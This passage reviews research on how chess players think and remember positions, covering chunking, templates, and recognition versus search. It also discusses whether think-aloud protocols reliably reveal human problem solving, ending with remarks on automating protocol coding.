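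They explained these small numbers with a set of about twenty rules that connect a familiar situation with a response. One rule is to recapture if the opponent has just captured something, and another is to move a more valuable piece away if it is under attack. The situation usually calls for a *function*, the job that the move has to do. An attack on a piece calls for a defence, which can mean capturing the attacker, adding a defender, putting another piece in between, pinning the attacker, or moving the threatened piece. The player recognises the situation, one rule comes to mind, and it yields only the one or two moves that do the job.

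At eleven positions, the player's move continued a plan he had already begun. In these cases he often skipped Black's reply to see where the plan would lead.

The rules accounted reasonably well for 39 of the 53 positions and less satisfactorily for the other 14. In seven cases, a rule should have produced moves that the player did not mention. Newell and Simon could find no rule at all for two moves, and for two others the choice of rule was very uncertain. In a few positions, two rules seemed to operate together, although the theory allows only one.

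Using about twenty rules for 53 positions simplifies the data only a little, and roughly half of the rules account for only one move each. To avoid inventing rules just to fit this player, Newell and Simon required every rule to be common knowledge among players of similar strength, so that other players could check it. This makes it plausible that the player knew the rules, but he might have worked out some of the moves instead of recalling them. Newell and Simon thought he was more likely to have recalled a move when he named it at once, with no sign of reasoning.

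The player's judgements were simpler than those of the programs. Many chess programs added up weighted scores for material, mobility, king safety and other features. The player normally stopped as soon as something had clearly changed and gave one reason, such as winning a piece, isolating a pawn or losing time. He weighed a piece against a pawn, but never an advantage of one kind against a drawback of another. De Groot's players had usually done the same, though some also made sweeping judgements, such as calling a position won without explaining why.

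It is less clear whether the player had anything like the preset level at which NSS accepted a move. Newell and Simon found one striking sign that he did. In the five episodes after he asked whether there was anything else, he considered much poorer moves than at other times, including capturing a protected pawn with a knight. He seemed to have lowered his standards to see everything available.

### What the programs lacked

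Some elements of human play had no close counterpart in the chess programs of 1964:

- Players redefined the problem as they went along. One of de Groot's subjects decided that White would have to profit from a certain weakness, and took this as his working assumption without testing it.
- They used global concepts, such as a weak king side or a closed position. The programs had only rough equivalents, mostly inside their scoring of positions.
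- They went over a line quickly and later came back for a closer look. Shaw called this "rough cut, fine cut". The MIT program did something a little like it when it scanned all the legal moves to decide which ones to examine in depth.
- They devoted some episodes to exploring and others to proving or disproving a particular idea, and searched differently in each.
- They discovered a move in one line and tried it in another. The only exception that Newell and Simon knew of was a program by John McCarthy that found checkmates in two moves.
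- They worked backward from a position they wanted to reach. Newell and Simon noted that new versions of the mating program were beginning to do this.

Newell and Simon concluded that the player was an information-processing system "different in organization, but similar in componentry" to the existing programs. Like the programs, he generated moves, looked ahead and evaluated positions, but he combined these activities differently.

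Newell and Simon reached this conclusion without writing a program that reproduced the player's analysis. In their earlier work on logic, they had compared a student's remarks with the trace of a running program. Here they proposed a search strategy and two sets of rules, and compared these with the protocol by hand. Nobody could yet run the rules to see whether they would produce the 25 episodes or a very different analysis.

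Several parts of such a program were still missing. The rules did not determine when a new move was worth an interruption, when to try a more unusual response, or when to stop thinking and play. They also did not explain how the player came to consider only eight of the dozens of legal first moves. He named the winning capture less than a minute and a half into the session, before he had searched anything.

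## What chess players recognise without searching

The club player probably named the winning capture so early because something about the position suggested it. The best players de Groot studied, who searched no more than the others, also found good moves almost at once, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones. De Groot thought the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

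One memory test did separate the two groups. De Groot showed players a position from a master game they didn't know, took it away after 2 to 15 seconds, and asked them to set it up on another board. According to Gobet's *Expert Memory* (1998), a grandmaster who saw the positions for no more than five seconds placed 93% of the pieces correctly, while the weakest player placed about 50%. Newell and Simon noted that the weakest player was still good enough to play occasionally in local tournaments.

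### Three players and two boards

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tried to find out what a master sees in a few seconds of looking at a board. Earlier work suggested that masters recall randomly placed pieces no better than weaker players do, so their general memory is probably ordinary. Chase and Simon proposed that a master remembers the board in *chunks*, groups of pieces that each count as one unit, much as a reader remembers "horse" as one word rather than five letters. If short-term memory holds about five chunks and a master can recall twenty pieces or more, each chunk must contain four or five pieces.

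Chase and Simon tested a master, a class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. The positions came from published games. Half were from the middle game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, and half from the endgame, with 12 to 15. They made eight more by rearranging the pieces of real positions at random.

Each player did two tasks. In the copying task, the position stayed in view to the player's left, and he rebuilt it on an empty board in front of him, glancing at the original as often as he liked. In the memory task, he saw the position for five seconds and then rebuilt it while a partition hid the original. If he made a mistake on a real position, he cleared the board, looked for another five seconds and tried again, until he got it right.

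Chase and Simon used the copying task to find out how long a pause between chunks lasts. They assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, but the gap averaged about three seconds when the player looked back at the position between pieces. The memory task had no glances to count, so they took any pause of more than two seconds to mark the start of a new chunk.

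This rule could easily have been arbitrary, so they tested it. For every two pieces placed in succession, they recorded whether one attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or type. If long pauses fall between chunks, pieces placed just before and after a long pause should be related about as often as any two pieces on the board, and pieces separated by a short pause much more often.

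Pieces of the same type and colour on adjacent squares, with neither defending the other, made up about 22% of the pairs placed with a short pause between them and about 1% of those with a long pause. Chance would give about 1%. Most of the pairs in this category were pawns side by side. Across all combinations of relations, pairs with short pauses in the memory task closely resembled those placed within one glance in the copying task, with a correlation of 0.89. Pairs with long pauses mostly occurred at about chance rates, with one clear exception. Even after a long pause, players often placed a piece next to the last one and in a defensive relation with it, apparently using the half-built board as a reminder.

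Picking up the pieces also takes time, which might have caused some of the pauses. So Chase and Simon repeated the experiment with players naming the pieces aloud or writing them on a diagram, and got the same results.

| Memory task, first attempt | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed correctly, middle game | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Pieces placed correctly, endgame | 8 | 7 | 4 |
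| Pieces in the first chunk, middle game | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Number of chunks, middle game | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The master got 16 pieces right, well below the scores of de Groot's masters. He complained that some of the positions looked unreasonable and that others caught the game in the middle of an exchange. Chase and Simon then used nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, none of them in mid-exchange. The master got 81% of the pieces right, the class A player 49% and the beginner 33%. The master recognised four of the nine games within a second, but did hardly any better on those than on the other five.

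Most of the master's chunks were ordinary. Of the 77 that Chase and Simon identified in his middle-game and puzzle positions, 47 contained a chain of pawns, and 60 belonged to three familiar types: pawn chains, castled kings with their defenders, and clusters of pieces of one colour. The beginner tended to group pieces by the same kinds of relation as the master, so the two seem to differ more in how many patterns they know than in what they consider a pattern.

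The chunks fitted the theory less well. A master was supposed to hold a few large chunks, and no more of them than other players. His chunks were larger than the others', at least at the start of each attempt, but they averaged only about two and a half pieces, and he recalled more of them. Chase and Simon suggested that he might have organised chunks into bigger groups that their method could not detect. He might also have guessed where some pieces belonged. Chase and Simon tried to exclude such guesses by leaving out the part of an attempt where long pauses came with errors, but this would miss correct guesses, which a master often makes. De Groot had found that someone can get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting up an average position from master games.

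### Scrambled boards

All three players did worse on the random positions than the beginner had done on real ones, and the master did no better than the others. This result became the standard demonstration in psychology textbooks that experts have better memories only for meaningful material from their own field.

Stronger players do recall random positions slightly better than weaker ones. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments in which players had seen random positions for ten seconds or less. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in every experiment except Chase and Simon's own. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would come out ahead in at least 12 of 13 experiments less than 0.2% of the time. Most of the individual experiments had not detected the effect because it was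 small and they had tested few people. For every 400 points of Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, players recalled about one more piece on random boards and about five more on real positions.

In the experiments for which Gobet and Simon had the figures, masters put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did, which suggests that they were not guessing more. There is also little sign that masters have better memories in general. In a 1927 study, they did better than non-players on tests that involved chess but no better on the others.

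Gobet and Simon's explanation was that a random arrangement sometimes contains a familiar pattern by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will notice more of these. A computer simulation also recalled more of the random boards as it learned more patterns from real games. So the correction supports the chunking theory. It is harder to explain with theories in which masters remember the plan or meaning of a position, since a scrambled board has no plan to remember.

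### PERCEIVER and MAPP

Two programs implemented these ideas. PERCEIVER, which Simon and Michael Barenfeld described in 1969, simulated a player's eye movements. Their analysis of an expert's eye movements had indicated that he was looking at, among other things, how pieces attack and defend each other. A player does this before starting to consider moves, in a phase that the chess programs of the time lacked.

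In later eye-tracking work, strong players often looked at an empty square between important pieces instead of at any one of them, according to de Winter et al. This has led researchers to argue that experts use peripheral vision to take in a whole group at once. Gobet makes a similar point about masters' habit of looking at the edges of squares.

In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin combined parts of PERCEIVER with EPAM, a general model of memory, to make MAPP. The new program simulated de Groot's memory test. In outline, it works like this:

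1. It looks at the position and picks out pieces.
2. It sorts what it finds through a *discrimination net*, a branching series of questions about features, such as whether there is a white pawn on a certain square. Each answer leads to another question, until the program reaches a pattern it has stored.
3. It puts a label for that pattern in short-term memory, which has room for only a few labels. The pattern itself stays in long-term memory.
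4. Once the position is out of sight, it uses each label to find the stored pattern and puts those pieces on the board.

MAPP's short-term memory is no larger than a person's, so it can recall more only by storing more patterns or larger ones. It placed more pieces correctly than class A players but fewer than masters, and it tended to place the same groups of pieces as people. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its performance to estimate that a grandmaster knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Many later writers give the figure as 50,000, which makes the estimate sound more precise than it was.

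The psychologist Dennis Holding thought 50,000 was too many. Chase and Simon themselves had thought their master could need only a "modest vocabulary" of variations on about half a dozen types. The number depends partly on what counts as the same pattern. If a player uses one chunk for a castled king on either side of the board, the total can be much smaller than if each side needs its own. In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon found that players recalled mirror-image positions less well than the originals. This suggests that chunks are tied to particular squares, which favours the larger estimates.

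Simon and Chase compared the number of patterns to the vocabulary of a competent English speaker, and thought that learning so many would take at least ten years, or about 10,000 hours. But according to the theory, learning a new pattern, or chunk, takes about eight seconds. At that rate, a player could store 50,000 in about 111 hours. The rest of the time must go on other things, such as coming across the patterns and learning how to respond to them.

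### Templates and CHREST

Timing posed a more serious problem for the chunking theory. Five seconds is too short to learn a new chunk, so the player's record of the position should be a few labels in short-term memory, and any other task should push them out. Neil Charness tested this in 1976 by making players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding the position, sometimes while doing another task. Their recall dropped by only 6 to 8%. Even looking for the best move in a different position had little effect on recall.

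In later experiments, masters saw several positions in a row, for five seconds each, and then tried to rebuild them all. They could rebuild four or five with reasonable accuracy. One player, whom Gobet and Simon trained to link each position with a famous player's name, could recall as many as nine, placing up to 160 pieces correctly. Some chunks in these experiments had as many as 15 pieces, far more than those reported in 1973. If masters hold one such chunk for each board, short-term memory is big enough for the task. But any particular arrangement of 15 pieces is rare, so a player would need to know an enormous number of them to recognise one often.

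Template theory, which Gobet and Simon proposed in 1996, avoids this difficulty. In positions that a player has met often, a chunk develops into a *template*, with a fixed core of pieces and *slots* for the details that vary. A template for a familiar opening might fix the pawns and leave open where a bishop stands. Filling a slot takes less than a second, so a player can fill several during a five-second look. Unlike MAPP's patterns, templates can also contain information about plans and likely moves.

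CHREST, the program that implements template theory, has reproduced the main results with several boards. One version also simulated players' eye movements in considerable detail. Gobet compared template theory with three others and concluded that it fitted the evidence best. He was judging his own theory, and slots were added partly to account for the results they explain. But the theory was specific enough to run as a program, and he could show where a vaguer rival had difficulty.

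According to one rival theory, masters quickly store each piece on a kind of mental chessboard. Gobet calculated that, if the theory is taken literally, they would have to store a piece every 160 milliseconds to take in a full board in five seconds. Experts who had trained themselves to memorise digits or restaurant orders needed at least a second for each item.

### Recognition or search

MAPP simulated how players remember a position, but not how they find a good move in it. Chase and Simon linked the two with productions, in which a familiar pattern on the board is the condition and suggesting a move is the action. The player then makes this move in the *mind's eye*, an internal picture of the board, where the new position may contain other familiar patterns that suggest a reply. Recognition can therefore happen at every step of a search, and the better it is, the fewer moves the player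 has to consider.

In *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, VanLehn (1988) summed up a bolder idea, that expertise lets people "substitute recognition for search". Everyone in the dispute over chess agreed that masters look ahead, but they disagreed about whether recognition or search contributes more to a player's strength.

Holding's SEEK theory (for search, evaluation and knowledge) gives search the main role. According to the theory, masters search more and better than other players, judge the resulting positions more accurately, and know more. Much of their knowledge is general, and they remember the gist of a position instead of a set of patterns. This view had some plausibility because computers played chess mainly by searching. But Gobet complained that nobody had described SEEK's mechanisms in enough detail to build a working model.

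One way to test the two views is to cut a player's thinking time. If strength comes mainly from search, a master in a hurry should play much worse. A 1988 study by Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared fast games with normal ones and found only a small loss of quality. But the study relied on two grandmasters' opinions of the moves, which did not distinguish masters from much weaker players even in normal games, so it may have missed a larger loss.

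In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon studied Garry Kasparov's matches against national teams, in which he played four to eight opponents at once. They reported that he performed only slightly below his normal rating, despite having much less time for each move. This is striking evidence that a great player can play very well with little search, but it comes from one exceptional person whose results varied a good deal. With four more matches included, his median performance was 2682 Elo points, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points.

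Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a larger sample in 2003. They took games from six years of a tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters played both rapid chess and *blindfold* chess, in which they could not see the position. They compared these with slower games between the same players. They used a strong chess program to look for blunders, generally moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the best one.

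| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Less than 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | About the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst took the increase in blunders from classical to rapid chess as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had allowed. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players made only 36% more blunders with less than a sixth of the time, and he argued that the increase should have been larger if search were the key. He also pointed out that counting blunders misses the small errors that often decide games between grandmasters.

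Neither side had worked out how large the increase should have been, which is hard to do. A program that considers all 30 or so moves at each turn must examine about thirty times as many positions to look one turn further. With five-sixths less time, it would lose only about half a turn of depth, while a player who considers two moves at each turn would lose between two and three turns. A theory based on search can therefore predict a small or large loss of depth, depending on how selective the search is. The blunder rate in the blindfold games was not reliably different from that in the rapid games, so these players could evidently search quite well without seeing the board, although they may have played more cautiously.

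Gobet had already combined recognition, search and the mind's eye in a 1997 model called SEARCH. In the model, stored patterns can deepen a search by supplying moves automatically, or shorten it by letting the player evaluate a position at once. On balance, stronger players look further ahead. With 150,000 chunks, which is meant to approximate a grandmaster, the model gets 62% of its moves from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. These figures are predictions about a player's thinking, and a record of the moves in a game cannot confirm them.

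Chess is so complicated that it is hard to measure how far ahead players look. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. Two players take turns placing tokens on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. In an earlier version of the study, van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) explain that they wanted a game that was new to the players, hard enough to reward thinking several moves ahead, and simple enough to model on a computer. They checked their model against the moves players chose, how long they took, and where they looked.

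As people got better at the game, they searched more deeply. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the work, treats this finding as an important contribution to the debate over recognition and search. The finding is good evidence that learning to plan further ahead is part of getting better, at least in a small and unfamiliar game. It does not necessarily conflict with de Groot's findings, because even his weakest players had already played chess for years. People may learn to look further ahead early on, and later improve mostly by knowing which moves are worth considering.

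## What a close match to spoken thoughts proves

The researchers who studied the four-in-a-row game could check their model against moves, thinking times and eye movements. Newell and Simon relied mostly on speech. Their case that a program explains a person's thinking has three premises:

1. People who think aloud report the steps of their thinking.
2. The program goes through the same steps.
3. No other theory accounts for those steps as well.

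The conclusion is that the person thinks as the program does, at least on that problem. Together the premises would be a good reason to believe this, but they don't guarantee it, since someone may come up with a better theory later. The best-known attack was on the claim about speech.

### Whether people can report their own thinking

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. On this view, people explain their own actions by picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would.

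One of their main examples was a 1931 experiment by the psychologist N. R. F. Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. One solution, which most people missed, was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked about the room and casually set a cord swinging. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

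When Maier asked how they had thought of it, they gave answers like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier had also given some people a useless hint beforehand by twirling a weight on a cord. Those people all said the useless hint had helped and the moving cord had not.

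Nisbett and Bellows later compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Their subjects read a file about a woman and rated her on four qualities. The experimenters varied several facts about her, such as whether she was attractive, and measured how much each fact changed the ratings. The subjects said how much each fact had influenced them, and observers who had not read the file guessed how much influence each would have.

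In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Quality | Subjects' reports and actual effects | Subjects' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The subjects were right about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. Everyone has some idea of what ought to make a person seem intelligent. On the other three qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

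This is a good test to apply to a protocol. An outsider who knew the rules of the logic exercise might well guess that the engineering student would reject rule 8 because it loses a letter, but would find it much harder to guess that he would carefully prepare an expression for rule 7 and only then notice that one R needed a "not". So the student's detailed remarks look less like general theories about how people solve problems than the answers Nisbett and Wilson collected do.

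### Saying what is in mind and explaining it

Ericsson and Simon replied that psychologists had lumped together very different kinds of speech. They distinguished three levels:

- **Level 1:** a person says aloud something that is already in words, such as a number they are repeating to themselves.
- **Level 2:** a person puts into words something they have in mind in another form, such as a picture.
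- **Level 3:** a person does extra thinking in order to speak, for example to give reasons or to report only certain kinds of thought.

On their account, speech at the first two levels may slow a person slightly but doesn't change the course of the work. Speech at level 3 can change it, because the person has to attend to things they would otherwise ignore. Thinking aloud is meant to stay within the first two levels.

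The wording of a question matters too. If a researcher asks someone, "Did you use X as a subgoal?", the person can say yes without remembering anything. "Did you use any subgoals?" is better, because the person has to supply X. The best evidence is an unprompted remark made while working on the problem, such as "First I'll try to get X."

Ericsson and Simon found three problems with the studies that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed. Some of the questions led people to theorise. In one experiment, the researcher told people that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why they supposed they had. In many studies, the researchers asked their questions after the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory. Some questions were about information that people had never had in mind. A person in one experimental group cannot remember why they behaved differently from people in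 another group, because they never made that comparison. This last objection applies to the experiment with the woman's file, since its "actual effects" came from comparing groups.

Ericsson and Simon also read Maier's results differently. Everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step had mentioned the moving cord. Those who didn't mention it said the solution had come all at once. Ericsson and Simon took this to mean that the cord had led directly to recognition, with no intermediate steps to remember. When Maier pressed them, people may then have wrongly credited the useless hint because they were trying to fill a gap. That is plausible, but it also means that people can fill such gaps without realising it.

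On the point that matters for Newell and Simon, the two sides were closer than Hurlburt's (1990) *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* suggests when it treats their dispute as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that people report just these things when they think aloud.

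The remaining disagreement is about what produces those results. The professor may really have pictured monkeys, and the picture may have helped, but it doesn't explain how he found the solution. The student's remarks are likewise good evidence that he considered using rule 6 to remove an "implies", but much weaker evidence that he found the rule by looking up a difference in something like GPS's table of connections.

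Some passages in a protocol also deserve less trust than others. For example, Subject 3's remark beginning with "because" may have been an explanation for the experimenter.

There is good evidence that what people say while they work agrees with what they do. William Verplanck claimed otherwise in 1962, based on an experiment in which people sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were following. They put about 72% of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct rule only 48% of the time, so they seemed to know more than they could say.

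But someone who doesn't know the rule will still choose the right pile half the time. If people knew the answer for 44% of the cards and guessed on the other 56%, they would get 44 + 28 = 72% right. Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell pointed this out in 1963. They also found that people put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This shows that people followed the rules they stated, but it doesn't show how they came up with those rules.

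### What people leave out, and whether talking does harm

Even an accurate protocol is incomplete. The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker wrote that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that people won't report the steps by which they recognise something familiar, which may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and will report little of what they have practised until it is automatic. It also predicts that they will tend to stop talking when a problem becomes very demanding.

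Most adults can add 3 and 4 without any intermediate step to report. But when they multiply 17 by 45 in their heads, they might first work out that 7 × 45 is 315, and they could report that number.

These omissions are systematic. In their protocols, chess masters are likely to say least about recognition, which Chase and Simon considered central to chess skill. People also speak one word at a time, so a protocol tends to make thinking look like a series of separate steps. Protocols are therefore rather weak evidence for Newell and Simon's claim that people search one step at a time, although the two had other evidence for it.

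Talking might also change the thinking itself. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, tested this with *insight problems*, in which people typically get stuck and then see the answer suddenly. They ran four experiments:

1. They interrupted people partway through a problem. Some had to describe their strategy so far and others did something unrelated. Those who described their strategy solved fewer problems.
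2. They repeated the result and showed that the interruption had not helped the other group.
3. They asked people to think aloud as they worked, without telling them what to talk about. This made them worse at insight problems but had no effect on other problems.
4. They encouraged people to consider different approaches. Thinking aloud still did harm.

The third experiment is the most serious challenge to Ericsson and Simon, because it used the kind of talk they considered harmless. Schooler and colleagues suggested that talking keeps people's attention on things they can easily put into words, which might stop them from retrieving a less obvious idea from long-term memory.

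Earlier evidence had been unclear. Ericsson and Simon had cited a 1973 study by Robert Weisberg and Jerry Suls as showing that thinking aloud did no harm, but in that study 24% of the people who thought aloud solved the problem, compared with 44% of those who worked silently. The figures came from separate experiments that differed in other ways, so something else may have caused the gap.

Later experiments gave mixed results. In some, thinking aloud did not impair performance on insight problems. In others, people who thought aloud lagged behind those who worked silently for at least the first half of the time allowed, but about as many solved the problem in the end.

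The results are fairly reassuring for Newell and Simon's tasks, because logic exercises and letter puzzles are more like the problems on which talking had no effect. But a theory tested mainly on people who were talking could miss ways of thinking that talking disrupts.

### How much freedom the researcher has

Even if a protocol is accurate as far as it goes, a program might match it only because the researcher had so many ways to adjust the program. Newell and Simon themselves warned of this in 1961, when they compared GPS with the student.

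GPS shows how large the problem can be. Its designers ranked six kinds of difference by difficulty, choosing from 720 possible rankings. Its table of connections has 72 yes-or-no entries, which record whether each of the twelve rules affects each kind of difference. Most of these entries left the designers little choice, since a rule either changes the order of an expression or it doesn't. But they chose the ranking and the tests that reject subgoals, and different choices could have changed the steps GPS took.

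Newell and Simon could choose among many possible versions of GPS, and the student's protocol contained only a handful of episodes to limit that choice, though few versions would reproduce them all. The safest way to test a fitted program is to compare it with data its designers did not use to fit it. The rest of the student's session could not provide that test, because GPS's trace ended before that part began.

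Each unspoken step that a researcher allows a program to take makes it easier to match the program to what a person said. Allowing such steps is sensible, because people leave things out. Waterman and Newell planned to allow them in a procedure for comparing a production system with a person's problem behaviour graph, the diagram of the steps the person took. If the program takes a step that is missing from the graph but doesn't contradict it, the program carries on until the two agree again. If they do contradict each other, the procedure goes back and tries to line them up differently.

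The researchers' own beliefs also influence the model. A program could reproduce Subject 3's results from the columns by storing them all in a table, but that would imply he had simply memorised that L + L + 1 is odd.

Waterman and Newell thought it plausible that the subject had memorised sums such as 5 + 5 but not L + L + 1. They therefore proposed to allow a program ready-made rules for adding single digits, but not one for L + L + 1. The subject's explanation of why R was odd supports this choice, but his results alone would fit a program with or without that rule.

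Newell and Simon also didn't compare GPS with a second program that solved the same exercise differently, such as one that chose rule 7 because the expression looked like that rule. They compared it only with the student. The claim that no other theory does as well therefore means only that nobody had tried another.

### When two processes count as the same

It isn't obvious what it means for a person and a program to take the same steps. Here are three ways to multiply 17 by 45:

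| Method | Intermediate results | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 45, plus 10 × 45 | 315 and 450 | 765 |
| 17 × 40, plus 17 × 5 | 680 and 85 | 765 |
| 15 × 45, plus 2 × 45 | 675 and 90 | 765 |

The main strength of protocols is that they record intermediate results, which can distinguish between methods that give the same answer. Someone who says "315" on the way to 765, for example, is probably using the first method.

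People can multiply 45 by 7 in different ways. One person might work out that 7 × 5 is 35, keep the 5 and carry the 3. Another might add 280 and 35. If someone says "carry the 3", the researcher can tell which method they used. If they say only "315", a program that carries and one that adds 280 and 35 will match the protocol of their spoken thoughts equally well.

Ericsson and Simon expected people to be able to report aloud the steps that last a second or two, but not the quicker processes inside them. A match can therefore show at most that the person and the program have the same goals and intermediate results in the same order, not that they produce each result in the same way.

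This is less damaging than it may seem, because Newell, Shaw and Simon never claimed that their programs worked like the brain in every detail. But they did need to say which details were part of the theory. In GPS, the order of the goals clearly was, while the way the computer stored them was not. The table of connections is harder to classify, because the protocol gives it little direct support, but without it the theory doesn't explain how a person knows which rule to try.

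Other evidence can sometimes reveal thinking that people don't put into words. Suppose one child adds by counting up from the larger number and another remembers the sums. Both may say only "17" when asked for 9 + 8. But the child who counts should take longer over 9 + 8 than over 9 + 2, while the child who remembers need not. Eye movements and mistakes can help in similar ways. If a program matches several kinds of evidence, the match is less likely to be accidental.

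A model can also predict behaviour very well without reproducing the process that causes it. The observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment predicted almost perfectly how various facts would affect judgements of the woman's intelligence, though they hadn't read her file or judged her themselves.

A statistical model trained on the recorded choices of many people might predict a person's next choice better than any production system without showing how the person arrived at it. To test it as a simulation in Newell and Simon's sense, researchers would have to find steps inside the model that correspond to steps in a person's thinking.

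### One person at a time

Newell and Simon wanted a theory of human problem solving, but each protocol shows only one person at work. Ohlsson, who used their method himself, thinks a main reason psychologists gave it up is that they had no way to combine such cases.

He illustrates the difficulty with a problem about a child's tower of coloured blocks:

- The black block is between the red and the green.
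- The yellow block is higher than the red.
- The green block is second from the bottom.
- The blue block is immediately below the yellow.
- The white block is lower than the black.

The question is which block is immediately below the blue one.

Some people try to picture the whole tower. From the bottom, the colours are white, green, black, red, blue and yellow, so the answer is red, the colour just below blue. Others rule out the colours one by one. The answer can't be white, for instance. If white were just below blue, black would have to be above both blue and yellow, but the clues put black below red, which is below yellow.

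These two groups think about the problem differently and need different programs. A psychologist can average their solution times but not their methods, since one group pictures a tower and the other rules out colours. Ericsson and Simon acknowledged in a 1984 book that one program can hardly account for several protocols, because people differ so much at this level of detail.

Researchers did look for ways to generalise. Ohlsson wrote a "strategy grammar" for problems like this one, a set of rules that could generate all the strategies he had found and predict some he hadn't. It captured what the strategies had in common, such as having some rule for when to look back at the text. But he could not say what it showed about problem solving in general, and he never wrote another.

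In 1983, Douglas Lenat proposed a broader regularity, that heuristics are most useful when they are very specific or very general. "Push the red button at the left front corner" explains exactly how to turn on one brand of projector, and "Find the power button" works for almost any electrical device. "To turn on a projector, press its power button" is less useful because it neither gives the button's location nor applies to other devices. Ohlsson knew of no other regularity of this kind and suspected that this one might be a fact about the world rather than about people.

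The method was also slow. Transcribing a 20-minute protocol and dividing it into phrases could take ten times as long as the session, or more. Working out the person's path and strategy usually took longer still. Ohlsson estimates a total of 10 to 30 hours of analysis for a single attempt at a problem.

| Analysis | Length of protocol | Pages needed to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon on DONALD + GERALD, 1972 | 20 minutes | 95 |
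| Ohlsson on a reasoning problem, 1990 | 4 minutes | 46 |
| VanLehn, 1991 | 90 minutes | 47 |

Few journals would print anything so long, and Ohlsson recalls that responsible supervisors steered their doctoral students away from such work. The method also fitted badly with the rest of experimental psychology, where a researcher usually starts with a hypothesis, changes one thing and measures the effect. Newell and Simon worked more like natural historians, who dissect an interesting specimen and describe it as fully as possible.

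Psychologists still ask people to think aloud, but they usually count the remarks of each kind and compare the totals between groups. Counting makes it easy to combine results from many people but discards the order of the remarks, which Newell and Simon considered the main information in a protocol. Two people who each mention three goals and two mistakes get the same score, even if one made both mistakes at the start and the other at the end. By 2012, Ohlsson knew of no recent published study that had used the full method.

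Ohlsson came to think that fitting a program to each step of one person's work was overfitting, in which a theory follows chance details that have no wider meaning. This seems too harsh for some details. The student remarked that he should have used rule 6 on only one side, which pointed to a kind of thinking that GPS lacked and that a count of his remarks would probably have missed. But further cases were needed to show whether the remark reflected something common or a passing thought, so single protocols were better for suggesting theories than for confirming them.

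The early analyses proved that a researcher could break down the process of solving an unfamiliar problem into definite steps and get a computer to repeat them, which had been in doubt. Ohlsson considers this their main achievement. Once a few studies had shown it, there was less to gain from showing it again.

### Getting a computer to do the coding

Waterman and Newell recognised early how much labour protocol analysis took, and hoped that programs such as PAS-I, which drew problem behaviour graphs, would make larger studies possible.

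PAS-I worked only on letter puzzles. It searched each phrase for key words and patterns, such as a letter followed by "is" and a digit, but did not attempt to analyse the grammar fully. It then combined neighbouring phrases. If a subject said that G was 1 and added "or 2" in the next phrase, the program recorded that G had to be 1 or 2.

People still had to type up the recording, add punctuation and divide the text into phrases. Waterman and Newell thought that three simple principles would divide Subject 3's protocol correctly about 75% of the time, but much of the necessary information was in his pauses and tone of voice. A computer working from the words alone would have trouble telling "make this a 6" from "make this A 6", where A is one of the letters in the puzzle.

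PAS-I also went no further than building the graph, which described one person's path. The researcher still had to work out the rules that would explain that person's choices. Waterman and Newell discussed how later programs might do this but had not written them.

Modern language models can handle broken, informal speech far better than a program that looks for key words. With them, researchers could realistically code hundreds of protocols instead of one and still keep the order of the steps. They could then fit a model of thinking to some people and test it on others, which was hardly practical when each attempt took days to analyse.

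Faster coding still requires interpretation. When a subject skips a step, PAS-I fills the gap using rules that anyone can read and dispute. A language model may fill it with whatever people usually do at that point, and it can be hard to find out why. If it does this often, the coded protocols will look more alike than the people's thinking was. Researchers would need to check a sample by hand and keep the steps people mentioned separate from those the model added.

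## How far means-ends analysis describes other problem solving

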